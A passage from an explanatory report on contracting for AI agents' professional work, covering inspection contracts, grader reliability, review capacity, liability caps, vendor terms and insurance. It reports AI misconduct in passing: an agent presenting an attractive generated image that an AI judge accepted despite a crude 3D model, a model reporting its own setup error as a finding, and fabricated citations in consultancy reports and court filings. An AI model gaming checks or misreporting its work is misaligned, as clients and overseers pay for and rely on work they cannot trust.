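Sometimes checking costs so much that the client gains nothing from the work. Saig and colleagues give an example in which the provider can use a free model whose work is worth nothing or a good model that costs 1 and produces work worth 2. A cheap signal looks the same for both models, so the client needs a full inspection, which costs 1, to tell which one ran. To get the good model, the client has to pay the provider 1 and spend 1 on inspection, so it gains nothing. If the client could trust the provider, the two together would gain 1. Much the same problem arises with a legal memo that takes another lawyer as long to check as to write.

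The rare inspections and very large payments described earlier would solve this in theory. In the example, the client could inspect one time in ten and pay 10 for work that passes. The provider still expects to earn 1 by using the good model, but inspection now costs an average of 0.1, and the client keeps 0.9. If it inspects one time in a hundred and pays 100, it keeps 0.99. The client can always do better with a lower rate and a larger payment, so no best contract exists. In practice, a provider who dislikes risk would refuse to depend on a rare, very large payment, and the client might not have the money to make it.

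Saig and colleagues prove that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. Under the first, the client can't commit to an inspection rate, so it inspects at random only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Under the second, the client never pays more for inspected work than for work it accepts uninspected. The second is closer to how clients usually buy, since they pay the agreed price and hold back money if they find a fault.

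Suppose the good model's work is worth 10 to the client and costs the provider 1 to produce, and an inspection costs 4. If the client always inspects and pays 1, it keeps 5. If it pays 2, inspects half the time and pays nothing for work that fails, a provider using the free model expects to earn 1, the same as it would earn with the good model after costs. The client then keeps 6, after paying 2 for the work and an average of 2 for inspections. Random inspection still saves money, but the fee has to rise as inspections become rarer, so the client can't cut them to almost nothing.

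Saig and colleagues also calculated the best contracts from real test results. In one experiment, the provider chose among three older OpenAI models to answer general questions. The cheap signal was whether the answer had more than 250 characters, and the costly check was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that beat the reference, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. The client gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract without a second stage. Short answers were worth inspecting partly because the cheapest model tended to write longer ones than the most expensive. A provider that knew the rule could tell its cheap model to be brief, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

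The other experiment used programming problems that software can test. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for a larger set of tests on work that had passed the first two. When tests cost more, it called for them only on work that had failed both, and when they cost more still, it left out the second stage. Three tests followed by 17 more gave the lowest total cost. A client buying work in bulk can plan the same way, but it needs to know beforehand how often each model succeeds.

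### How well experts and AI graders agree

Both stages need a reliable grader. The best evidence on reliability comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, in which practising professionals grade the work. OpenAI built one from real work products in 44 occupations, including law and accounting. In *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables for the same request. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An AI grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as less reliable than experts, and OpenAI doesn't use it to replace them.

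Agreement of 71% is low for a verdict that decides whether somebody gets paid. If each comparison had one right answer and experts erred independently, each expert would be right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time but would cost three times as much.

Graders agree more when the question is narrower. In *MKA* (2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks, human graders gave the same answer to yes-or-no criteria 99.8% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them on 96.2%. If a deliverable has 20 criteria and the AI grader's 3.8% error rate applies to each independently, it will misjudge at least one criterion in 54% of deliverables. Some errors came from rejecting wording that experts would accept as equivalent, so an honest provider could lose its fee if payment depended on the grade.

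Graders diverge much more on overall scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which uses business cases, two human graders came within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time. The AI grader and a human did so 40% of the time, and the AI grader scored 6.4 points higher on average. If a contract pays a bonus for scores above 80, a grader with that bias would award it to work that human graders would score at about 74.

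The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects used to test whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), graders spent 11.4 minutes on each decision and agreed on 94.4% of them. This figure overstates how reliable they were, because the agents of the time failed almost every project. Two graders who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When graders had to say which of two AI deliverables was better, or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time.

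The newest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, show a risk in AI graders that an average agreement rate would not reveal. The researchers built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications, adjusted it until it accepted older models' work as often as human graders did, and then ran it on newer models.

| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge |
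|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

A client that paid GPT-5.5's provider whenever this judge approved a project would have paid for nearly three projects for each one a person would accept. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. Noticing this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI judges are as weak at that as the agents they grade. The judge still ranked the AI models in almost the right order, so it could help a client choose between vendors.

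In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, trained experts still do all the official grading by hand, although this is slow and expensive. Human graders accepted 15.8% of the projects by Claude Fable 5, the best model in the results.

Later benchmarks try to check the work more thoroughly. The tasks in *DAYJOB* (2026) produce documents such as audit workpapers and credit memos, and the AI judge can act in the agent's working environment to verify the result. The legal benchmark built by Harvey, a legal AI company, now checks for invented facts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three judges grade each deliverable, and a deliverable that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication. Harvey's studies had found that fabrications strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred.

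### Why a benchmark score is not an acceptance test

The benchmark scores that vendors quote are a poor substitute for a client's own test, because they often don't measure whether the client could use the work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the newest version of OpenAI's test, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1866, on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. On the usual form of this scale, Opus would win about 82% of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model, but the rating doesn't show whether a client would accept either model's work. The three leading models are within 10 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error of about 26 points on each rating.

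Scores that count the share of criteria a model meets can mislead in the other direction. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of their research organisation, Epoch. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a small experiment too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it reported this as a finding about the models. A report with such a mistake could meet most of the criteria and still be worthless.

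Some benchmarks therefore count a task only if the model meets every criterion. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) use this standard for Harvey's legal benchmark. When Artificial Analysis first ran that benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks in a test of reading long professional documents. A model that meets each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would pass a task with 13 criteria only about a third of the time. This standard is closer to a real acceptance decision, although a client would usually accept work despite a missing page number.

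Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from the old and new versions of its legal test. Vals AI, which runs Harvey's tasks separately, warns against comparing scores across its own versions or with those from Artificial Analysis. A contract that requires "at least 30% on the legal benchmark" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the version and the tester.

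The tasks are also tidier than real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A high score would not show that a model could do a whole job. In OpenAI's test, the model gets one attempt and can't ask the client to clarify the request. A client can use a benchmark to choose which three vendors to test. Its own test can then run each agent, as the vendor has set it up, on the client's documents and check for the mistakes that would cost the client most.

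### Human reviewers as the scarce resource

If AI graders need human checking, the amount of AI work a firm can safely buy depends on how much its people can review. The best evidence so far comes from software, where a colleague normally reviews every proposed change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted each of them to complete twice as many changes with AI. The company met that target in ten months. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

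| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra changes without it.

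The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects don't lead to reversals, and the reversal rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. It would be even weaker evidence of quality in professional work, where mistakes take longer to surface.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar thinning of review. Compared with early 2024, reviewers in June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI, and 46% as many on other changes. Yet the share of other changes that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so a client that asked only whether a person had reviewed the work would have seen no difference. Part of the fall in comments may come from longer code that needs fewer comments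 per line.

It is harder to tell how much of this is misplaced trust in AI and how much is lack of time, since reviewers might approve without comment for either reason. He and colleagues found that changes written by AI received about 9% more human comments than otherwise similar changes, which doesn't suggest that reviewers approved them without scrutiny. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. But 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, so the person checking an AI's work often starts from an AI's account of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which the human reviewer was often steering the agent rather than reviewing its work independently. He and colleagues also cite evidence that people perform worse when they use AI on tasks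 beyond its ability.

A client can use reviewers' limited hours where they prevent the most loss. Suppose a check costs $25, an undetected mistake costs $400 and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. Checking an item is worth the cost only if the chance of a mistake is above 25 / (0.8 × 400), or about 8%. The entries that the manufacturer's agent clears are wrong about 3% of the time, so rereading all of them would cost more than it saves. If a mistake in an unlimited-liability clause could cost $5,000, the threshold is 0.6%, and a lawyer should read every such clause.

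The client should also limit how much work the provider delivers. If two lawyers can properly check 80 contracts a month and the provider delivers 200, 120 will go without a proper check. The client should test its reviewers too, by planting mistakes in the work. If a reviewer finds only four out of ten, the client can find out whether they are overloaded, badly trained or trusting the agent too much.

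### Who should check

The provider can check the work with the least effort, because it has the agent's records and does the same work for many clients, but it also profits when the check finds the work good. The Illinois protocol shows how to use a checker with this conflict of interest. The producing party's own lawyer judges a sample of documents without knowing how the review had classified each one, and the other side sees what the review missed. A client can ask a provider to check its work the same way, as long as the client or a neutral party draws the sample.

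The client knows what the work is for and bears the loss if it is wrong, so it is the natural checker for a job like an account reconciliation. It is poorly placed to check a tax opinion that it bought because it lacked the expertise, and if the fee depends on its verdict, it also has a reason to find fault. A third party, such as another law firm, is a better checker for the tax opinion. Paying a firm to redo every opinion would cancel the saving from using an agent, so the client could have it check a few chosen at random and any that are disputed. Neither the client nor the agent's provider should be able to drop the firm because of an unwelcome verdict.

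Another AI model can read everything, which is impractical for human checkers. It is most useful before delivery. In the Remote Labor Index tests, the Center for AI Safety had a separate critic agent review each deliverable and send it back for improvement, which made the work better. A model that decides payment needs more care. The client can correct the model's acceptance rate by having experts regrade a sample of its verdicts, as litigators do with discards. Suppose a model approves 900 of 1,000 deliverables, and experts regrade 100 of the approved ones and 50 of the rejected ones. If they find 90 and 10 acceptable, then about 810 + 20 = 830 of all the deliverables are acceptable, so the acceptance rate is about 83%, not 90%. The client has to repeat this whenever the provider changes its agent, since the Center for AI Safety's judge went wrong on models that were new to it.

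Comparing two checkers' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes both missed. If one finds 30 mistakes in a batch, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, they have found 36 between them. The second checker caught 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%, so its 24 finds suggest a total of about 40, with about four still unfound. This works only if a mistake missed by one checker is no more likely to be missed by the other. Two copies of one model may miss the same mistakes, so the calculation could wrongly suggest that almost none are left.

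The manufacturer might first have a program confirm every quotation. A model from another company would then reread all the entries the agent cleared, and a lawyer would examine any it flags. Each month the lawyer would also reread 50 random cleared entries, including some the second model also cleared, because otherwise nobody would learn what both models miss. With 80 contracts a month, the 50 entries would add about $16 to each $40 review. After six months the company would have its 300 entries and could estimate recall.

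## Who pays when the work is wrong

Even a client that checks a random sample of its agent's work every month will miss some mistakes. The contract determines who bears the resulting losses, and therefore how much reason the provider has to be careful.

### How a liability cap weakens care

Suppose an AI agent writes a report on a company the client plans to buy, and there is a 1% chance that a mistake in it will cost the client $1 million. A specialist could check the report for $3,000 and cut that chance to 0.2%, which would lower the expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls such a precaution cost-justified because it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

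Suppose a $3,000 check lowers the chance of a $1 million error from 1% to 0.2%. A provider liable for the whole loss would buy the check, because it reduces the provider's expected payment by $8,000. If a liability cap limits what the provider owes to $100,000, the check reduces its expected payment by only $800, so it skips the check.

The provider breaks even on the check when its exposure, the most it could have to pay, is

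cost of the check / reduction in the chance of a mistake = $3,000 / 0.008 = $375,000

A cap above $375,000 is therefore enough to get this check done, even though it is far below the client's possible loss. A check that reduces the risk less per dollar needs a higher cap. If another $1,000 would cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.05%, the client would want that check too, but the provider would pay for it only if it stood to lose more than about $667,000.

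A provider with few assets behaves as if its liability were capped at what it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a party with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) states this as a rule that damages equal the harm up to a limit, and equal the limit for any greater harm. So a client that negotiates unlimited liability from a start-up with $100,000 in the bank gets the same care as one that accepts a $100,000 cap. A large group can limit its liability in the same way by selling its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

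Such a provider also has little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's party bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. The client can require insurance in the contract, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance improves care only when the insurer can observe how careful the provider is, and weakens it otherwise. Asset and insurance requirements can also keep out small providers that would have done good work.

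The liability rule also affects whether the provider checks its work. Under strict liability it pays for every mistake, and under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose reasonable care means doing the $3,000 check. A provider that does the check then owes nothing even if a mistake gets through, so checking removes its whole 1% risk. The check becomes worthwhile at an exposure of $300,000, compared with $375,000 under strict liability. Shavell proves that a negligence rule generally induces proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. However, the client bears the remaining 0.2% risk and has to be able to prove whether the check took place. A client that can't get a high cap can therefore benefit considerably from naming the check in the contract and requiring a record of it.

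Raising the cap can benefit both sides. With the $100,000 cap and no check, the provider expects to pay $1,000 and the client expects to lose $9,000. If the provider were fully liable, it would spend $3,000 on the check and expect to pay $2,000, so it would need $4,000 more in fees than before. The client would save $9,000, so both would be better off with any fee increase between $4,000 and $9,000.

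Vendors still have reasons to cap their liability. The same report could support a $20,000 purchase or a $20 million one, and a vendor that accepted full liability at the same price for everyone would attract the clients with the most at stake. A fully protected client would also have less reason to check the work. Mayer Brown adds that fees may be small compared with the harm an agent can do and that neither party can model the risk well, so arguments about liability may determine how the whole deal is structured.

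### What AI vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer should not rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Anthropic doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate, and it limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees, including for claims of negligence and product liability.

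The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs, and it has a similar cap. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms, lists the same cap in the version dated January 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI added more detail about agents. Its *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of its personal agents, called dots, and for supervising them in a way that suits the task.

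The legal AI company Harvey sells to law firms and legal departments. Its *Platform Agreement* (2026) describes the service as a research tool whose output "is not legal advice". Harvey promises professional and workmanlike service by suitably skilled employees, but that promise covers its staff, not what the model writes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Harvey | English law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
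| Who answers for accuracy | Customer | Customer | Customer | The firm, to the standard of a competent solicitor |
| Usual cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees or $250,000, whichever is greater | No lower than the compulsory insurance, £2 million or £3 million a claim |
| Profits lost because of a mistake | Excluded | Excluded, except for gross negligence and a few other breaches | Excluded | Often recoverable if foreseeable, unless the contract excludes them |

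Caps based on fees are especially low for AI work because the work is cheap. The manufacturer in the earlier example sends its vendor 80 contracts a month at $40 each, or $38,400 a year. The vendor's agent misses 10% of the risky clauses, which costs the manufacturer an expected $96 per contract, or about $92,000 a year. If the vendor capped its liability at 12 months of fees, losses in an ordinary year would exceed the cap, and the vendor would owe nothing for the excess. IBM's small monthly penalties in Indiana had a similar weakness.

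The date used to calculate the cap also matters. OpenAI counts payments in the year before the event that caused the liability. Anthropic's wording refers only to "the previous 12 months", so a client that stopped using the service two years before finding a mistake might face an argument that its cap is zero.

Vendors accept more risk for some problems other than wrong answers. All three will defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, and their liability caps don't apply to this promise, which is known as an indemnity. Harvey also doubles its cap for data breaches, to at least $500,000. The vendor has the most control over these risks because it chose the training data and runs the security. It also chooses the model and how to test it, but the terms leave the customer with nearly all of the risk of a wrong answer.

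A disclaimer doesn't stop a product from giving advice. OpenAI reworded its policy on legal and medical advice in October 2025, but according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. Professionals have less freedom to disclaim. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't limit liability for future malpractice unless another lawyer advises the client on that agreement. The law does cap some professionals' liability. Deloitte's Australian letters, for example, carry a notice that a scheme under Professional Standards Legislation limits its liability.

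### Selling the service instead of the software

*Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by the US law firm Faegre Drinker, traces the gap to the type of contract. Vendors mostly sell agents on standard terms for online software, under which they promise that the system will be available but not that its work will be right. The firm considers this tolerable for a chatbot whose answers the customer reads, but not for an agent that is supposed to finish a process by itself.

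Under one proposal, the vendor would run the agent, sell the finished service as an outsourcing company does with its employees, and answer for the quality of the work. The contract would set measurable levels of timeliness, quality and volume, with a remedy if the vendor misses them. Those levels would be relaxed when the tools are unavailable for reasons outside either party's control. The client would approve each function the agent performs.

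If the vendor refuses, Faegre Drinker advises adding error rates and turnaround times to the software contract, along with a right to audit the agent. Software vendors can usually audit their customers but don't grant the same right in return. A fee based on cost savings wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can save money and still make mistakes.

Under the service model, a provider can owe its customer far more than it can recover from its own supplier. Suppose the vendor that reviews the manufacturer's contracts accepts liability of up to $200,000 a year and pays a model company $6 in computing per review, or $5,760 a year. If the model company caps its liability at 12 months of fees, the vendor could recover at most that amount for mistakes the model caused. The vendor has to absorb the difference, insure against it or charge customers for it. A small vendor without insurance may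 be unable to pay what it has promised.

### Legal routes to compensation

A client that has lost money can usually try four kinds of claim.

To win a contract claim, the client must show that the provider broke a promise, so a provider that promised nothing about accuracy has little liability in contract for errors. American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions such as intentional wrongdoing and, in many states, gross negligence. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act lets a court strike down an unreasonable exclusion of liability in one party's standard terms, though judges are reluctant to do this when both parties are well-advised companies.

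A provider is liable in negligence only if it owed the client a duty of care and fell short of it. Courts readily find a duty when someone is injured, but they are much more cautious about purely financial losses, which are nearly all that bad professional work causes. Professionals are an important exception because they invite clients to rely on their skill. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which a bank carelessly vouched for a customer's finances. The judges accepted that such a duty could exist, but the bank won because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". An AI vendor whose terms tell customers not to rely on its outputs would make a similar defence.

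**Misrepresentation.** A party that makes a careless false statement can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and it didn't expect the passenger to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

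The tribunal's ruling against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, so inesboutemadja's *Your Insurance Doesn't Cover Your AI Agent* overstates its effect in saying that it set the rule for a decade of AI liability. The case also concerned a company's liability to its own customer. A business that lets a vendor's agent talk to its customers is in Air Canada's position. If it had to compensate a customer, it would have to recover the money from the vendor under the vendor's terms.

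A client could also claim that the vendor misrepresented the agent, for instance by advertising 98% accuracy. But contracts commonly have the client declare, as Harvey's customers do, that it hasn't relied on any statement outside the agreement, so the client should have the figure written into the contract. Regulators can also act on false advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission said the company hadn't tested whether its service performed like a lawyer.

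Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it wasn't careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim, so it won't help a company that loses money because of a wrong tax return. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally, and its preamble says that purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. The directive could apply if an agent's faulty engineering calculation led to a collapse that injured people. For financial losses, a business in the EU still depends on its contract and on national law.

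Of these routes, contract is the one the client can improve before anything goes wrong.

### Who may sign

Many kinds of professional work need no licence. Anybody can sell strategy advice, and in England anybody can give general legal advice, but only authorised people and firms can do some legal work, such as conducting a lawsuit. American states restrict the practice of law more broadly, and their definitions of it vary. Only registered auditors can audit companies, and in Britain an individual senior auditor signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, anybody who prepares tax returns for pay needs an identification number from the tax authority and must sign the return, but only lawyers, certified accountants and a few other groups can represent clients before the authority without restrictions.

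An AI agent can't hold any of these licences, but a firm built around an agent can. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system can write a first reminder letter for £2 and take a case through to trial. It needs the client's approval for each step, and it can't propose case law, an area where the regulator saw a high risk of invented citations. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms.

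Garfield.Law's clients therefore get a duty of care, a regulator and an insurer, none of which come with a software licence. The firm can offer these partly because its work is narrow. A mistake in a £4,000 claim can't cost much more than that, and the firm's insurance covers millions. The arrangement would be harder to copy for advice on acquisitions.

A signature can also save the client money. In the United States, taxpayers can often avoid the 20% penalty for an inaccurate return by showing that they relied in good faith on a competent adviser who had all the facts. The Tax Court has mostly rejected attempts to avoid the penalty by blaming tax software.

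Professional bodies have responded to AI mainly by applying their existing rules for supervising junior staff. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, managers of law firms should set policies and train people, and how much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings, and that leaders of firms must take practical steps to prevent this. The same month, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits and reported that the six largest firms didn't formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Supervisors could therefore check individual files but had little basis for judging whether a tool made audits better or worse.

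### When a signature gives control

Suppose a senior lawyer spends ten hours a month approving 200 contract reviews that an AI agent wrote. That is three minutes each, enough to read a summary but not the contract. The lawyer's signature barely lowers the chance of a mistake, but it gives the client somebody to sue, which has some value if the lawyer is insured. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame when a system they hardly control fails.

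Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case from November 2026 in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited AI-generated cases. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That seems fair to the local lawyer, whose signature nevertheless added nothing to the quality of the brief.

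A signer can also have time to check and still not know what needs checking. In a Los Angeles lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, the company's lawyers admitted that AI had invented cases in their filings (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's legal database and that it checked its own citations. The false citations spread across eight filings. California's State Bar expects lawyers to understand what such tools can and can't do.

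A signature gives real control if the signer can see the evidence, has time to examine it, knows what the tool has and hasn't checked, and can stop the work without being punished for the delay. The client can test this by asking how often the signer sends work back. If one deliverable in ten is defective and the signer catches 80% of the bad ones, the chance of 50 approvals in a row is about 1.5%. A signer who has approved 50 in a row is probably not checking, unless the agent's defect rate is much lower than one in ten. Planting a few mistakes would show whether the signer is checking.

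### What providers have paid

The best-documented refund for AI mistakes in professional work comes from Australia, where the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. According to CFO Dive, the contract was worth about A$440,000. In August 2025 a journalist passed on an academic's complaint that the final report cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

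The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to complete citations and summarise a court case, and acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department wrote that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the contract tied that payment to a report that met professional quality standards. Deloitte repaid the money, corrected the report and stood by its findings.

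The refund was a little over a fifth of the price because of the payment schedule, not any estimate of the harm. The clause worked because it made a specific sum depend on quality and because anybody could prove that a book didn't exist. A dispute about whether the review's recommendations were sound would have been much harder to win. One complaint was of this harder kind. The report cited a real article under the wrong title, to support a point about system design that the academic thought the article didn't make.

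The case also shows the limits of the economic argument about care. Checking the footnotes might have cost a few thousand dollars, and Deloitte stood to lose far more in money and reputation, so it had enough reason to check. But the people who prepared the citations didn't bear those losses, and the firm's policy hadn't reached them. A higher liability cap would probably not have prevented these errors, though a contract that required a record of every source check might have.

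Similar failures followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PwC publications on the Middle East cited invented sources. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) covers an allegation of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies. Firms publish research like PwC's and Accenture's to attract clients, so there may be no buyer to refund.

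Courts have imposed penalties on lawyers more often, and the amounts are mostly small.

- The State Farm lawyer had to pay $999.99, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. One cent more would have required a notice to the State Bar.
- A New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. The judge had also imposed a sanction that ended the case, the kind of penalty that falls on the client as well.
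- Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) puts the judgments she owes at more than $647,000, so a licence is no guarantee that a professional can pay.

In most of these cases, outsiders found the mistakes. The New York order at least required payment to the people who found them, and a client can likewise require the provider to reimburse whoever discovers an error. All of these cases involve citations, so we can learn little from them about how often agents' errors of judgment go unnoticed.

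### What insurers exclude and cover

A duty of care is of little use if nobody can pay for the harm, and insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Existing policies mostly still cover AI because their wording is general, so the exclusions will take effect at renewal. One exclusion quoted by the website InsureYourAgent applies to AI use "by any person or entity", which could deny cover to a firm whose subcontractor used AI without telling it.

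A client may choose a professional firm, such as a law firm, over a cheaper AI vendor largely because the firm is insured, and then find after the next renewal that the policy no longer covers work done with agents. The client should therefore ask every year for the policy's wording on AI. English solicitors are better protected, since their compulsory policies may contain only exclusions that the regulator allows.

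CSIS says insurers are retreating mainly because they don't know which models their customers run, for which tasks, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, an insurer's guide, discusses a similar risk, errors that repeat across transactions. If a model update made an agent misread the same clause for 1,000 clients, costing each $100,000, the losses would total $100 million. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured company.

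Some insurers do offer cover, and they tend to inspect the system first. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC, a start-up that combines a technical standard, audits in which testers try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agent proves. This fits Shavell's finding that insurance supports careful behaviour only if the insurer can observe it. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026.

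Other policies back a guarantee of accuracy. Munich Re insures a guarantee by Barker, which uses AI to value luxury goods held as collateral for loans. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference. Armilla's *AI Insurance* advertises a policy that pays for the customer's remedy when an agent misses a contractual target, and Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* mentions an accuracy warranty for a contract-review tool. Both Armilla documents are marketing, and neither shows how often the policies have paid.

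Barker's guarantee covers each wrong valuation, which works because a sale reveals the price. But a guarantee that a contract-review agent will find 90% of risky clauses pays out only if its average falls below 90%. If the agent finds 91%, the client gets nothing, even if one of the missed clauses costs it $1 million.

### Splitting the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests a similar principle for AI contracts, aligning responsibility with control, but concedes that it is hard to apply when a failure has several causes. The principle is easier to apply if the parties deal with each kind of error separately.

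For each kind of error, the party that can prevent it most cheaply should owe at least the cost of a check divided by the resulting reduction in risk, because that is enough to make prevention worthwhile. A party that notices an error, or plainly should have, and does nothing should bear the losses that follow. Any remaining loss should fall on whoever can absorb it most easily, often an insurer or the larger company.

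| Error | Who can prevent it | Who is likely to notice | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed contract clause | Provider | Client, often too late | A fixed sum per critical clause |
| Tax return that misapplies the law | Provider | Tax authority, if anyone | Penalties, interest, the cost of correction, and refunds lost for good |
| Tax return based on the client's wrong records | Client | Provider, if the records look odd | Nothing, unless it ignored a warning sign |
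| Invented evidence in a strategy study | Provider | Anybody who looks it up | The fee and the cost of checking the rest |
| Sensible strategy that fails | Nobody reliably | Everybody, but few can say why | Nothing beyond any fee tied to results |

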